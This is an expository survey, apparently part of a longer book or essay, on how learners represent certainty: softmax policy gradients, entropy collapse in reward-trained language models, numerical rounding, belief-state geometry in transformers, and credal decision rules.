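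The two learners that recover quickly have p − y as their gradient. Log loss is called the *matching loss* for log-odds because it produces this gradient, and squared error is the matching loss for a stored probability. Whether a learner saturates therefore depends on the combination of representation and loss, not on either alone. The two matched learners still differ in how far one mislabelled example would move them. It would take the learner in the last row from one in a million to 0.1, a jump of 50 decibels, but would move the learner in the first row by less than half a decibel.

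A Bayesian update adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever they start. The learner in the first row comes close to this while it is badly wrong, adding about 0.43 decibels per step. But that amount depends on the designer's step size, not on the strength of the evidence. The steps also shrink as the learner becomes right, so getting from even odds to a correct credence of 0.999999 takes about ten million steps. If the truth then changed, the learner would be back at even odds after 148 steps.

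### Rewards in place of labels

In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the learner the right answer. It tries an action, receives a reward, and makes actions that did better than expected more likely. Its *policy* is the probability it gives to each action. To handle more than two actions, designers usually replace the sigmoid with the *softmax* function, which gives action a the probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

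With two actions, the softmax probability of each action is the sigmoid of its logit minus the other's. If a trainer supplies the right answer and the classifier is trained with log loss, the gradient for each logit is again its probability minus 1 for the right answer, or minus 0 for any other. A softmax classifier therefore recovers from confident mistakes as easily as the first learner did.

With rewards, the vanishing factor comes back. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient of the expected reward for a single decision as

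$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr),$$

where r(a) is the reward for action a and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose one action earns 1, the other earns 0, and the agent starts with a probability of one in a million for the better one. With a step size of 0.1 and exact gradients, it needs about five million steps to reach even odds.

The factor π(a) appears because the agent learns about an action only by trying it. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that after one try, the chosen action's logit moves by the step size times (1 − π(a)) times the *advantage*, which is how much better the action did than expected. A rare action that succeeds therefore gets almost a full step. Learning is slow because the agent needs a million tries, on average, to take that step once. The gradient vanishes mostly because it averages this rare step over all tries.

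Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that softmax policies nevertheless reach the best policy eventually, provided that training has some chance of starting in every possible situation. They gave no rate, and conjectured that the time needed could grow exponentially with the number of situations. Mei and colleagues then proved that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and that it can't shrink faster. For a single decision, their bound is 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If c is one in a million, the bound is uninformative for the first trillion steps.

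In one example, an agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that starts by choosing them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 is close to the best policy after 100 steps. Another starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. It first moves towards the second-best action, which makes the best one even less likely, and it needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action.

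One remedy is *entropy regularization*. Entropy measures how spread out a policy is, and is 0 when the policy always chooses the same action. If the designer adds a bonus of τ times the entropy to the reward, the shortfall shrinks exponentially instead of as 1/t. But the bonus also changes the best policy, which becomes the softmax of the rewards divided by τ. With τ at 0.1, the agent in the example would end up choosing the second-best action 27 per cent of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest reducing the bonus gradually or turning it off after a while, but leave much of this problem open. They also point out that the bonus encourages all actions alike, including those about which the agent has nothing left to learn.

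Agarwal and colleagues proved that the exponential slowdown can be avoided with a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches 0. Entropy is milder because it can never exceed the logarithm of the number of actions.

The natural gradient method removes the factor π(a) altogether. For a single decision, it adds the step size η times each action's advantage A(a) to that action's logit, so that

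$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{\eta A(a)}.$$

This update has the same form as conditioning, with the exponential in place of the likelihood. In the example with two actions, the agent now reaches even odds after 139 steps instead of five million. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to get within a given distance of the best reward doesn't depend on how many situations or actions there are.

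But the rule requires the advantage of every action, including those the agent has never tried. An agent that estimates advantages from its own experience still has to wait until it happens to take the rare action. Changing the coordinates corrects the size of the step but provides no information about what the agent hasn't seen. Agarwal and colleagues also show a similar problem for an agent that stores its probabilities directly and must choose correctly many times in a row to reach any reward. If its probability of choosing correctly is below a quarter at every stage, its gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of choices required.

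### When the environment changes

A policy can also saturate on an action that used to be right. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* with MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They swapped the left and right controls halfway through 200,000 time steps. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the usual method never recovered. An entropy bonus didn't seem to help.

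Garg and colleagues' own method did recover after the swap. The usual update changes the chosen action's logit by (R − b)(1 − π(a)), where R is the reward and b is the agent's estimate of its average reward, and moves the other logits in the opposite direction by the same total amount. Their method adds R − b to the chosen action's logit and leaves the others unchanged. If b is accurate, the two updates are equal on average. But when the agent is almost certain to choose a, the usual update is close to zero whatever the reward, while the new one is not. After the swap, rewards fell far below b, so each choice lowered the logit of the action just chosen, and the policy became more even.

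This works only if the agent gets less reward than it expects or its rewards are noisy. In a simpler test with three actions and a saturated start, the new method learned when rewards were noisy, but neither method learned without noise. If b started too low, the new method did worse than the usual one because it reinforced whatever the agent did first. Its advantage was smaller on a second control task, Acrobot.

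### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each with a softmax over its whole vocabulary. Developers now train these models with rewards on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) confirms that the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to the token's probability in the usual algorithms, but not under the natural gradient.

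Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Without measures to prevent it, entropy fell to almost zero every time. On average, 73 per cent of the fall and 76 per cent of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Performance R followed entropy H along the curve

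$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with a and b fitted to each model and dataset. If the curve holds, performance can't exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches 0. The close fit doesn't prove that entropy is what limits performance, since both could level off because the model has learned what it can from the training problems.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a result about softmax, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses. For a small step,

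$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\ln \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\bigr),$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the tokens whose logits rise tend to be those that were already likely. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.325. Raising the likelier token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02, and raising the other's by 0.1 increases it by the same amount. A competent model's likely tokens are usually good ones, so rewards mostly strengthen what it already prefers. Cui and colleagues found that they could keep entropy up, and improve results, by restricting updates to the few tokens with the highest covariance.

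Later tests of this explanation disagree. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that the covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals across 11 training runs, with a median error of 12.7 per cent in the size of the change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses more complicated optimizers. That would affect only part of the explanation. The formula above follows from calculus and holds for small changes in the logits with any optimizer, but Cui and colleagues also assume that each logit changes in proportion to its token's advantage, and whether it does depends on the optimizer.

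Training can fail when entropy is high as well as when it is low. In the unstable runs that *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examined, entropy rose sharply as rewards collapsed. Holding back the tokens that would have increased entropy most made training more stable, while holding back those that would have reduced it most made the collapse happen sooner. Adding an entropy bonus could therefore make such a run worse.

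### Answers the base model almost never gives

Many of these training runs use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers per group, a solution with a probability of one in a million would appear in about one of every 125,000 groups. Can this training teach a model to give answers that the *base model*, the model before this training, almost never gives?

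In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that current reinforcement learning methods don't increase a model's reasoning capacity. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's recovered only a little of the loss, so low entropy explains only part of it.

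When one solution succeeds, the softmax update lowers the logits of the alternatives, including those that would have led to other correct solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies problems that the base model solves occasionally, and argues that training can destroy this ability before there is a chance to build on it.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. Most of the gains came from finishing an answer within the length limit or from being right more often on problems that the earlier model could already solve. Problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting those that only the earlier model solved. Even this small gain may include problems that the earlier model could sometimes solve, because a model that solves a problem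 once in 20 attempts will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

There is also good evidence on the other side. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew everything it had seen. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules. On the hardest problems, applying the rules one at a time took more space than the model had. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training that rewarded only the correct final letter, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

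The model learned to do this in stages. Most training problems could be solved one rule at a time, and at first the model just got better at applying the rules. Later it began to combine several rules into one valid step, which made the longer problems fit. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits.

This is compatible with the vanishing factor. The proofs about softmax policies treat every situation separately, but a network uses the same weights for many problems, so learning from problems where rewards are common can make good answers more likely on problems where rewards were absent. An answer can also be very rare even if none of its steps are. If it depends on 20 choices that the model makes correctly one time in ten, its probability is 10⁻²⁰, but each correct choice is common enough to learn from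 if it also earns rewards elsewhere.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from a small share of token choices. Their base model solved 10 per cent of a set of contest problems on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3 per cent. When the base model wrote the answers but took the trained model's preferred token wherever their first choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions, it solved 18.4 per cent. Making the base model begin with "Alright" was enough to raise its success rate from 10 to 13.2 per cent. With 256 attempts, the combined model solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, against 61.4 per cent for the trained model, so most of the single-attempt gain doesn't require the loss of variety that came with training.

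*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that have no measurable link to reasoning early in training but acquire one later, and interprets them as newly built. They could also be rare behaviours that training made common. On the evidence so far, ordinary training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but it can extend what the model can do when training on easier problems rewards the steps that harder ones require. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

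### Exact zeros that can still learn

Softmax never gives any option a probability of exactly 0. In *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), André Martins and Ramón Astudillo proposed *sparsemax*, which can. Sparsemax takes the list of scores and finds the closest list of numbers that are at least 0 and add up to 1. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every score and replacing negative results with 0, with the amount chosen so that the total is 1. With two options, the lower-scoring one gets a probability of 0 if its score is at least 1 point lower.

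An agent that updates by conditioning could never raise a probability of 0. Squared error would not help a sparsemax learner do so either, because a small change in the scores leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero. Log loss would be infinite if the right answer had a probability of 0. Martins and Astudillo therefore derived a loss for sparsemax whose gradient for each score is again p − y. If the right answer has a probability of 0, the gradient for its score is −1, the largest size it can have.

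Suppose the right answer's score is five points behind the wrong one's and the step size is 0.1. Each of the first 20 steps raises the right answer's score by 0.1 and lowers the wrong one's by 0.1, so the gap shrinks from five points to one while the probability of the right answer stays at exactly 0. Seven steps later, that probability is above one half. The learner can recover because it stores the scores, which still record how far behind the right answer is when the reported probability is 0.

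The matching loss also stops changing the learner once the right answer's logit is at least 1 higher than every other logit, because the loss and gradient are then exactly zero. Log loss keeps pushing a softmax learner's logits apart forever. All of this depends on a trainer supplying the right answer. A sparsemax policy that learned only from the rewards for its own choices would never try an action to which it gave a probability of 0, so it would never learn that the action was good.

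### Rounding to certainty

A softmax or sigmoid can still output an exact 0 or 1 on a real computer. Float32, a common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, has no number between about 0.99999994 and 1. A program that uses it to compute the sigmoid with the formula above returns exactly 1 for any logit over about 16.6, or 72 decibels. Float32 is far more precise near 0, where it can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁰. So it matters whether a program stores the probability that the pump has failed or the probability that it is fine. Float32 can represent a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, but it rounds the corresponding 0.999999999 to 1. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for large networks, has no number between about 0.996 and 1.

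The effect of this rounding on learning depends on the loss. If the output has rounded to 1 and the truth is 0, the gradient of log loss with respect to the log-odds is still 1, so the learner recovers normally. But the program must calculate the loss directly from the log-odds, because taking the logarithm of a rounded 1 − p would give minus infinity. With squared error, the gradient is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is exactly 0, so the learner can never recover.

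Rounding can stop a learner well before its output reaches 0 or 1. The learner that needed ten million steps started with a logit of −13.8, where neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.00000095 apart. Its first step was 0.0000001, which is so small that the sum rounds back to the old value, so in float32 the logit never changes.

Rounding also affects learners that already answer correctly. Lucas Prieto and colleagues studied this in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers often study it with small networks that learn arithmetic with remainders, and it usually requires *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Prieto and colleagues asked why networks without this penalty so often fail to get past memorization.

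Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can keep reducing log loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient comes to point mostly in this direction. The logits grow until the right answer's exponential is so large that adding the other exponentials doesn't change it in float32. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit is exactly zero. They call this *softmax collapse*. If it happens on enough examples, the network stops learning before it has found a rule that works on new ones.

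Two changes to training can keep the terms for the wrong answers from becoming too small to count in the softmax sum. One replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. The other removes the part of each update that merely scales up the weights. In tests, networks trained with either change went on to answer new examples correctly without weight decay.

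## In what form do trained networks hold uncertainty?

A softmax or sigmoid layer determines the form in which a network outputs its uncertainty, because it turns log-odds into probabilities at the last step. Before that step, the network may represent uncertainty differently in its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Training shapes these numbers, and no designer assigns them a meaning. Researchers have measured how a model's answers shift as evidence comes in, and the results suggest that the network represents uncertainty as log-odds. They have also tested whether a simple formula can recover a probability from the activations, and those results suggest ordinary probabilities.

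### Influences that add in log-odds

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements. Each of their five main datasets contains 1,000 such questions about a persona that the model rarely adopts by default, such as a narcissist or someone who finds life meaningless. To influence the answers, the researchers put up to 128 sample in-character answers into the prompt and added a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the activations at one layer. The vector is the model's average activations for in-character answers minus its average activations for the opposite answers.

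They then described the model's log-odds of answering in character with one formula:

$$\text{log-odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here b is the starting value, m is the strength of the steering vector, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The effects of steering and of the examples add together. The exponent makes each further example count for less than the one before. As an invented example, suppose b is −6 in natural units, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The first example then adds 1, the thirty-sixth adds only 0.08, and the model reaches even odds after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. An agent that treated the examples as independent evidence of equal strength would count them all equally. Bigelow and colleagues included the discount because earlier studies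 had found that models learn from prompts at a diminishing rate.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across the five datasets. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the model adopts readily. The formula works only for moderate steering, because very strong vectors pushed the answers towards 50 per cent however many examples the prompt contained. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

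This is good evidence about average behaviour. It also rules out the trivial explanation that the vector merely favoured the word "yes". Half the in-character answers are "yes" and half are "no", so such a vector would have helped on some questions and hurt on the others.

The mechanism is much less clear. Bigelow and colleagues interpret examples as evidence and steering as a change to the model's prior, but a change in the prior and an extra piece of evidence both add a number to the log-odds, so the fit would be the same either way. The fit also doesn't show that the model uses log-odds rather than a similar scale. The cumulative curve of a normal distribution, suitably stretched, stays within about 0.01 of the sigmoid everywhere and would presumably have fitted almost as well. The average could also rise in a smooth S even if the model switched abruptly on every question, provided the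 switch came after a different number of examples each time. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the model weighs evidence and in which layers.

### Probabilities in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside networks for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of symbols from *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. For example, a pump might move unseen between "fine", "worn" and "failed", and make a different mix of noises in each condition.

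An observer who knows these probabilities, but hears only the noises, can keep a *belief state*, which is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities for emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. After the observer hears x, the new list is

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } \eta\, T^{(x)}}.$$

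This is conditioning, with an allowance for the chance that the state has changed.

The main experiment had three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Together, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum plus a constant, to predict the three probabilities from the network's 64 final activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even for inputs not used in the fitting. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the formula again, all the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so having 64 numbers to fit with does not by itself explain the match.

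A second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for 31 per cent. The distinctions were readable only from the combined activations of all the layers. A network built by hand solves this task perfectly without the linear form, so that form isn't inevitable.

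Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the networks compute these beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, took up that question with networks that have a single attention layer. Attention is the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier positions, and it does so by adding. In these networks, each earlier symbol contributes the change that it alone would make to the probability of a hidden state S:

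$$p(S) + \sum_i \bigl[\,p(S \mid \text{symbol } i) - p(S)\,\bigr].$$

This sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1. If S starts at 0.5, and each of two symbols alone would raise it to 0.9, the sum is 1.3. Conditioning gives 0.988 if the symbols are independent evidence and the state does not change. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations just after attention, where evidence has been added up as changes in probability, form a different fractal from the ideal one. The next layer reshapes it into the correct belief states.

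Networks can also divide a large belief into parts. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of agents that respond to each other. They proved that if an observer's beliefs about two such agents start out independent, the beliefs stay independent as the observer watches. If one agent has three possible conditions and the other has six, a joint list of probabilities needs 17 free numbers, but two separate lists need only seven in total. The transformers held separate lists, which linear formulas recovered almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to the ideal predictions for the new belief. The same intervention worked less well on some of the other processes they tried.

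All these networks had been trained on the process whose hidden states the researchers looked for. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six existing language models with up to nine billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, so the language model had to infer the process from the prompt. Linear formulas recovered the belief states with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Inserting a different belief state moved the model's predictions to match that state, while inserting a random one did not move them towards the same predictions. The researchers chose processes that language models predict well, so results may be weaker for other processes.

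In more natural text the fit is looser. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered it along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token the direction had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Each token carried only 0.2 to 0.4 decibels of evidence about the direction, less than the smallest change that Good thought a person could feel. A small transformer trained on these documents still tracked the direction with an R² of 0.49. A linear formula identified the direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer. But a transformer trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and the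 rest from having learned how it changes.

### Do the two findings conflict?

They need not conflict, because a list of several thousand activations has room to hold a belief in more than one form. Balcells and colleagues could recover the logarithms of the next-letter probabilities about as well as the belief states. A linear formula recovers the probabilities themselves because they are weighted sums of the belief state. Their logarithms are not weighted sums of it, so the network must make them available in some other way.

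Balcells and colleagues suggest that the network forms the belief state first and then computes from it the log-probabilities that softmax needs. In most cases, when they changed the belief state at a layer beyond the first third of the network, the log-probabilities in later layers changed to match. The network tended to undo changes made at earlier layers. Probabilities in the middle of the network and log-odds at the output would then be two stages of one calculation. This could plausibly reconcile the findings, but the experiments concern different beliefs. Nobody can calculate an ideal probability for "the model is playing a narcissist" as one can for the state of a hidden Markov model.

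Bigelow and colleagues found that, in the layers they steered, the same steering vector shifts log-odds by about the same amount from any starting point. This excludes one simple possibility, that the vector always adds the same amount to a probability, because it would then shift log-odds far more when the probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near the middle.

Both lines of research measure errors in probability, so a formula that gives 0.001 when the right answer is one in a million has a negligible error, although the two are 30 decibels apart. The results therefore describe moderate beliefs well but show little about how a network stores the near-certainty that makes a belief hard to reverse.

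Even when a linear formula can read a belief from a network's activations, the activations may follow a curve as the belief changes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about a hundred numbers the model's predictions matched that distribution. As the mean was varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curved path. Pushing them in a straight line from the 300 end towards the 700 end gave predictions centred on 500 but far too spread out, whereas following the curved path largely kept the spread right. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distance between activations that feed a softmax is most naturally measured by comparing the output distributions they produce. The paper uses this idea, which also underlies the natural gradient, to steer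 one concept while disturbing others as little as possible.

### Two kinds of fifty-fifty

Users normally see only a network's output, whatever the network holds inside. Like any single credence, one softmax output cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from the mystery coin, because it can be 0.5 for both. Larger logits do not indicate more evidence, since logits of 10 and 10 give the same 0.5 as logits of 0 and 0.

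A series of outputs can separate the two, because the probability for the mystery coin should move more after each toss. Averaging ratings loses such differences. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how happy or sad a story was, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. They could predict the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings from the model's activations with linear formulas. But an average of 5 can come from a confident 5 or from an even split between 0 and 10.

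In *evidential deep learning*, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, the network outputs an evidence count of zero or more for each possible answer. Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads credence over possible probabilities. Counts of 0 and 0 give the uniform distribution for the mystery coin, and counts of 50 and 50 give the distribution for the tested coin after its hundred tosses. Ignorance is usually scored as the number of possible answers divided by the sum of that number and the total evidence, which is 1 for the mystery coin and 0.02 for the tested coin.

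Critics object that training does not make these counts match the evidence the network has seen, because training examples have labels but no correct amount of evidence. Suppose the data contain one head and one tail from a coin, and the designer uses a common loss, the log loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. Counts of 0 and 0 give a loss of 1, while counts of 50 and 50 give 0.698. Larger counts bring the loss closer to 0.693, so minimizing it pushes the network to overstate two tosses as a hundred or a million. If the designer instead scores only the average probability, counts of 0 and 0 give the same loss as 50 and 50.

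Designers therefore add a penalty on evidence. But a thousand tosses, half of them heads, give the same average loss as two tosses with one head, so a network free to fit this coin would settle on the same counts in both cases. The strength of the penalty would determine those counts. An evidential network may still output lower counts for unfamiliar inputs because of how it generalises, so the counts can be a useful warning, even though they don't measure how much the network has learned.

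### Networks that output ranges

Other designers make the network output a credal set. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the example of a review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A classifier might assign a 60 per cent probability that the sentence praises the service, either because it was trained on few such hedged sentences or because readers disagree about the sentence. More training data would help only in the first case.

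The CREDENCE system starts from an existing language network and adds five small predictors, called heads, which differ in their settings. Each head gives a probability for every concept, such as praise for the service, and the lowest and highest of the five probabilities form a range for that concept. A separate output predicts how much human annotators disagree. The heads and this output are trained together, and in the main design the underlying network stays fixed. The table shows results on restaurant reviews for the version built on DistilBERT, a small language network.

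| Method | Accuracy (%) | Correlation of uncertainty with errors | Correlation of ambiguity with annotators' "unknown" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 69.5 | 0.142 | 0.287 |
| Five separately trained networks | 71.1 | 0.201 | 0.345 |
| CREDENCE | 68.2 | 0.251 | 0.742 |

CREDENCE was slightly less accurate, but its uncertainty predicted its errors better, though still weakly. On a dataset of 28 emotions, the correlation between its uncertainty and its errors was only 0.089. Its large advantage in the last column is less surprising, since CREDENCE has an output trained on annotators' disagreement. Five heads on the same network may also agree because they make the same mistake, which would narrow the range without making the prediction more reliable.

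Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, make the training labels imprecise. If 70 per cent of annotators say that a picture shows a cat, the label becomes the set of all distributions that give "cat" at least 0.7. A pessimistic head trains against the distribution in this set that makes its loss largest, and an optimistic head against the one that makes its loss smallest. If there were three possible animals and the heads could fit this picture freely, the pessimistic head would give "cat" 0.7 and the other two animals 0.15 each, while the optimistic head would give "cat" a probability of 1. The predicted set consists of all mixtures of the two outputs. Wang and Chau report a good overall balance of accuracy, calibration and detection of doubtful cases, compared with competing methods.

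However, their way of building labels has an odd consequence for the coin. If 100 of 200 annotators say "cat" and the rest say "dog", the label requires only that one of the two gets at least 0.5. Strong evidence of an even split therefore produces a range as wide as if there had been only two annotators who disagreed. The set shows which probabilities the labels allow under this rule, not how little data the network has seen.

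A third system, CreWare (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*), accounts for the amount of data directly. It starts from a trained network and counts the training examples whose activations resemble those of the new input, giving closer ones more weight. The labels of these examples yield a best estimate. The credal set contains every distribution under which the labels are at least a chosen fraction as likely as they are under the best estimate. If the nearby labels are evenly split between two answers and the fraction is one-tenth, the ranges are as follows.

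| Weighted number of similar examples | Range for either answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.003 to 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

This system distinguishes a known even chance from ignorance, and it can start from a vacuous belief and still learn. It avoids belief inertia because it drops distributions that fit the data badly instead of conditioning them all. It compares each distribution with the best one on all the data at once, so the set never becomes empty. In tests on classification, on shifted data and in reinforcement learning, Löhr and colleagues found that the system avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance. Its weak point is the measure of similarity, which comes from the network's own activations. If the network maps a new input close to familiar ones, the range will be too narrow.

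Even a well-made range doesn't completely separate chance from ignorance. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) measures ignorance by the width of the range, and chance by how far a distribution within it is from certainty. If the probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, its distance from the nearer certainty lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so an agent that doesn't know the probability also can't know how much of its uncertainty is due to chance.

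A language model can state a range without any special output layer, by writing "between 20 and 60 per cent". The limit on a single softmax does not apply, because the model can use as many words as it needs. But it may have learned the phrase from people who write such ranges, and ordinary training on text doesn't tie the width of the range to the evidence in the prompt. One could use coin tosses to test whether the width depends on the evidence. If it does, the stated range for the chance of heads should narrow as the prompt lists more tosses and stay the same when the prompt repeats tosses already listed.

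## How should an agent act on a set of probabilities?

An agent with a single probability distribution can weight each outcome by its probability and take the action with the highest expected value. With a credal set, an action's expected value may vary across the distributions in the set, and so may the best action. When the best action varies, the agent needs a further rule to choose.

Suppose a pump has stopped because of a fault in either the motor or the seal. The agent can send a technician with a motor kit, a seal kit or a general kit. A motor or seal kit saves 10 hours of downtime if it matches the fault and none if it doesn't, while the general kit saves 4 hours either way. The agent's probability of a motor fault ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

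| Kit | Expected hours saved if motor fault has probability 0.2 | If 0.5 | If 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Seal | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| General | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under *maximin*, the agent takes the action whose lowest expected value is highest, which here is the general kit. Under *E-admissibility*, part of a rule that Isaac Levi proposed, it may take any action that has the highest expected value under at least one member of the set. This allows the motor kit or the seal kit but not the general kit, because under every member one of the special kits has an expected value of at least 5 hours. So the two rules share no permitted action. A third rule, *maximality*, excludes an action only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every member, and it allows all three kits.

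*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six decision rules for the same sets of probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that three rules, maximin, E-admissibility and maximality, all reduce to maximizing expected value when the set has one member, and that all three reject an action if another does better under every member.

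The general kit guarantees a saving of 4 hours. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the special kits gives an expected saving of 5 hours under every probability distribution in the set. A maximin agent that can randomize should therefore prefer the coin toss, although it might then save no time.

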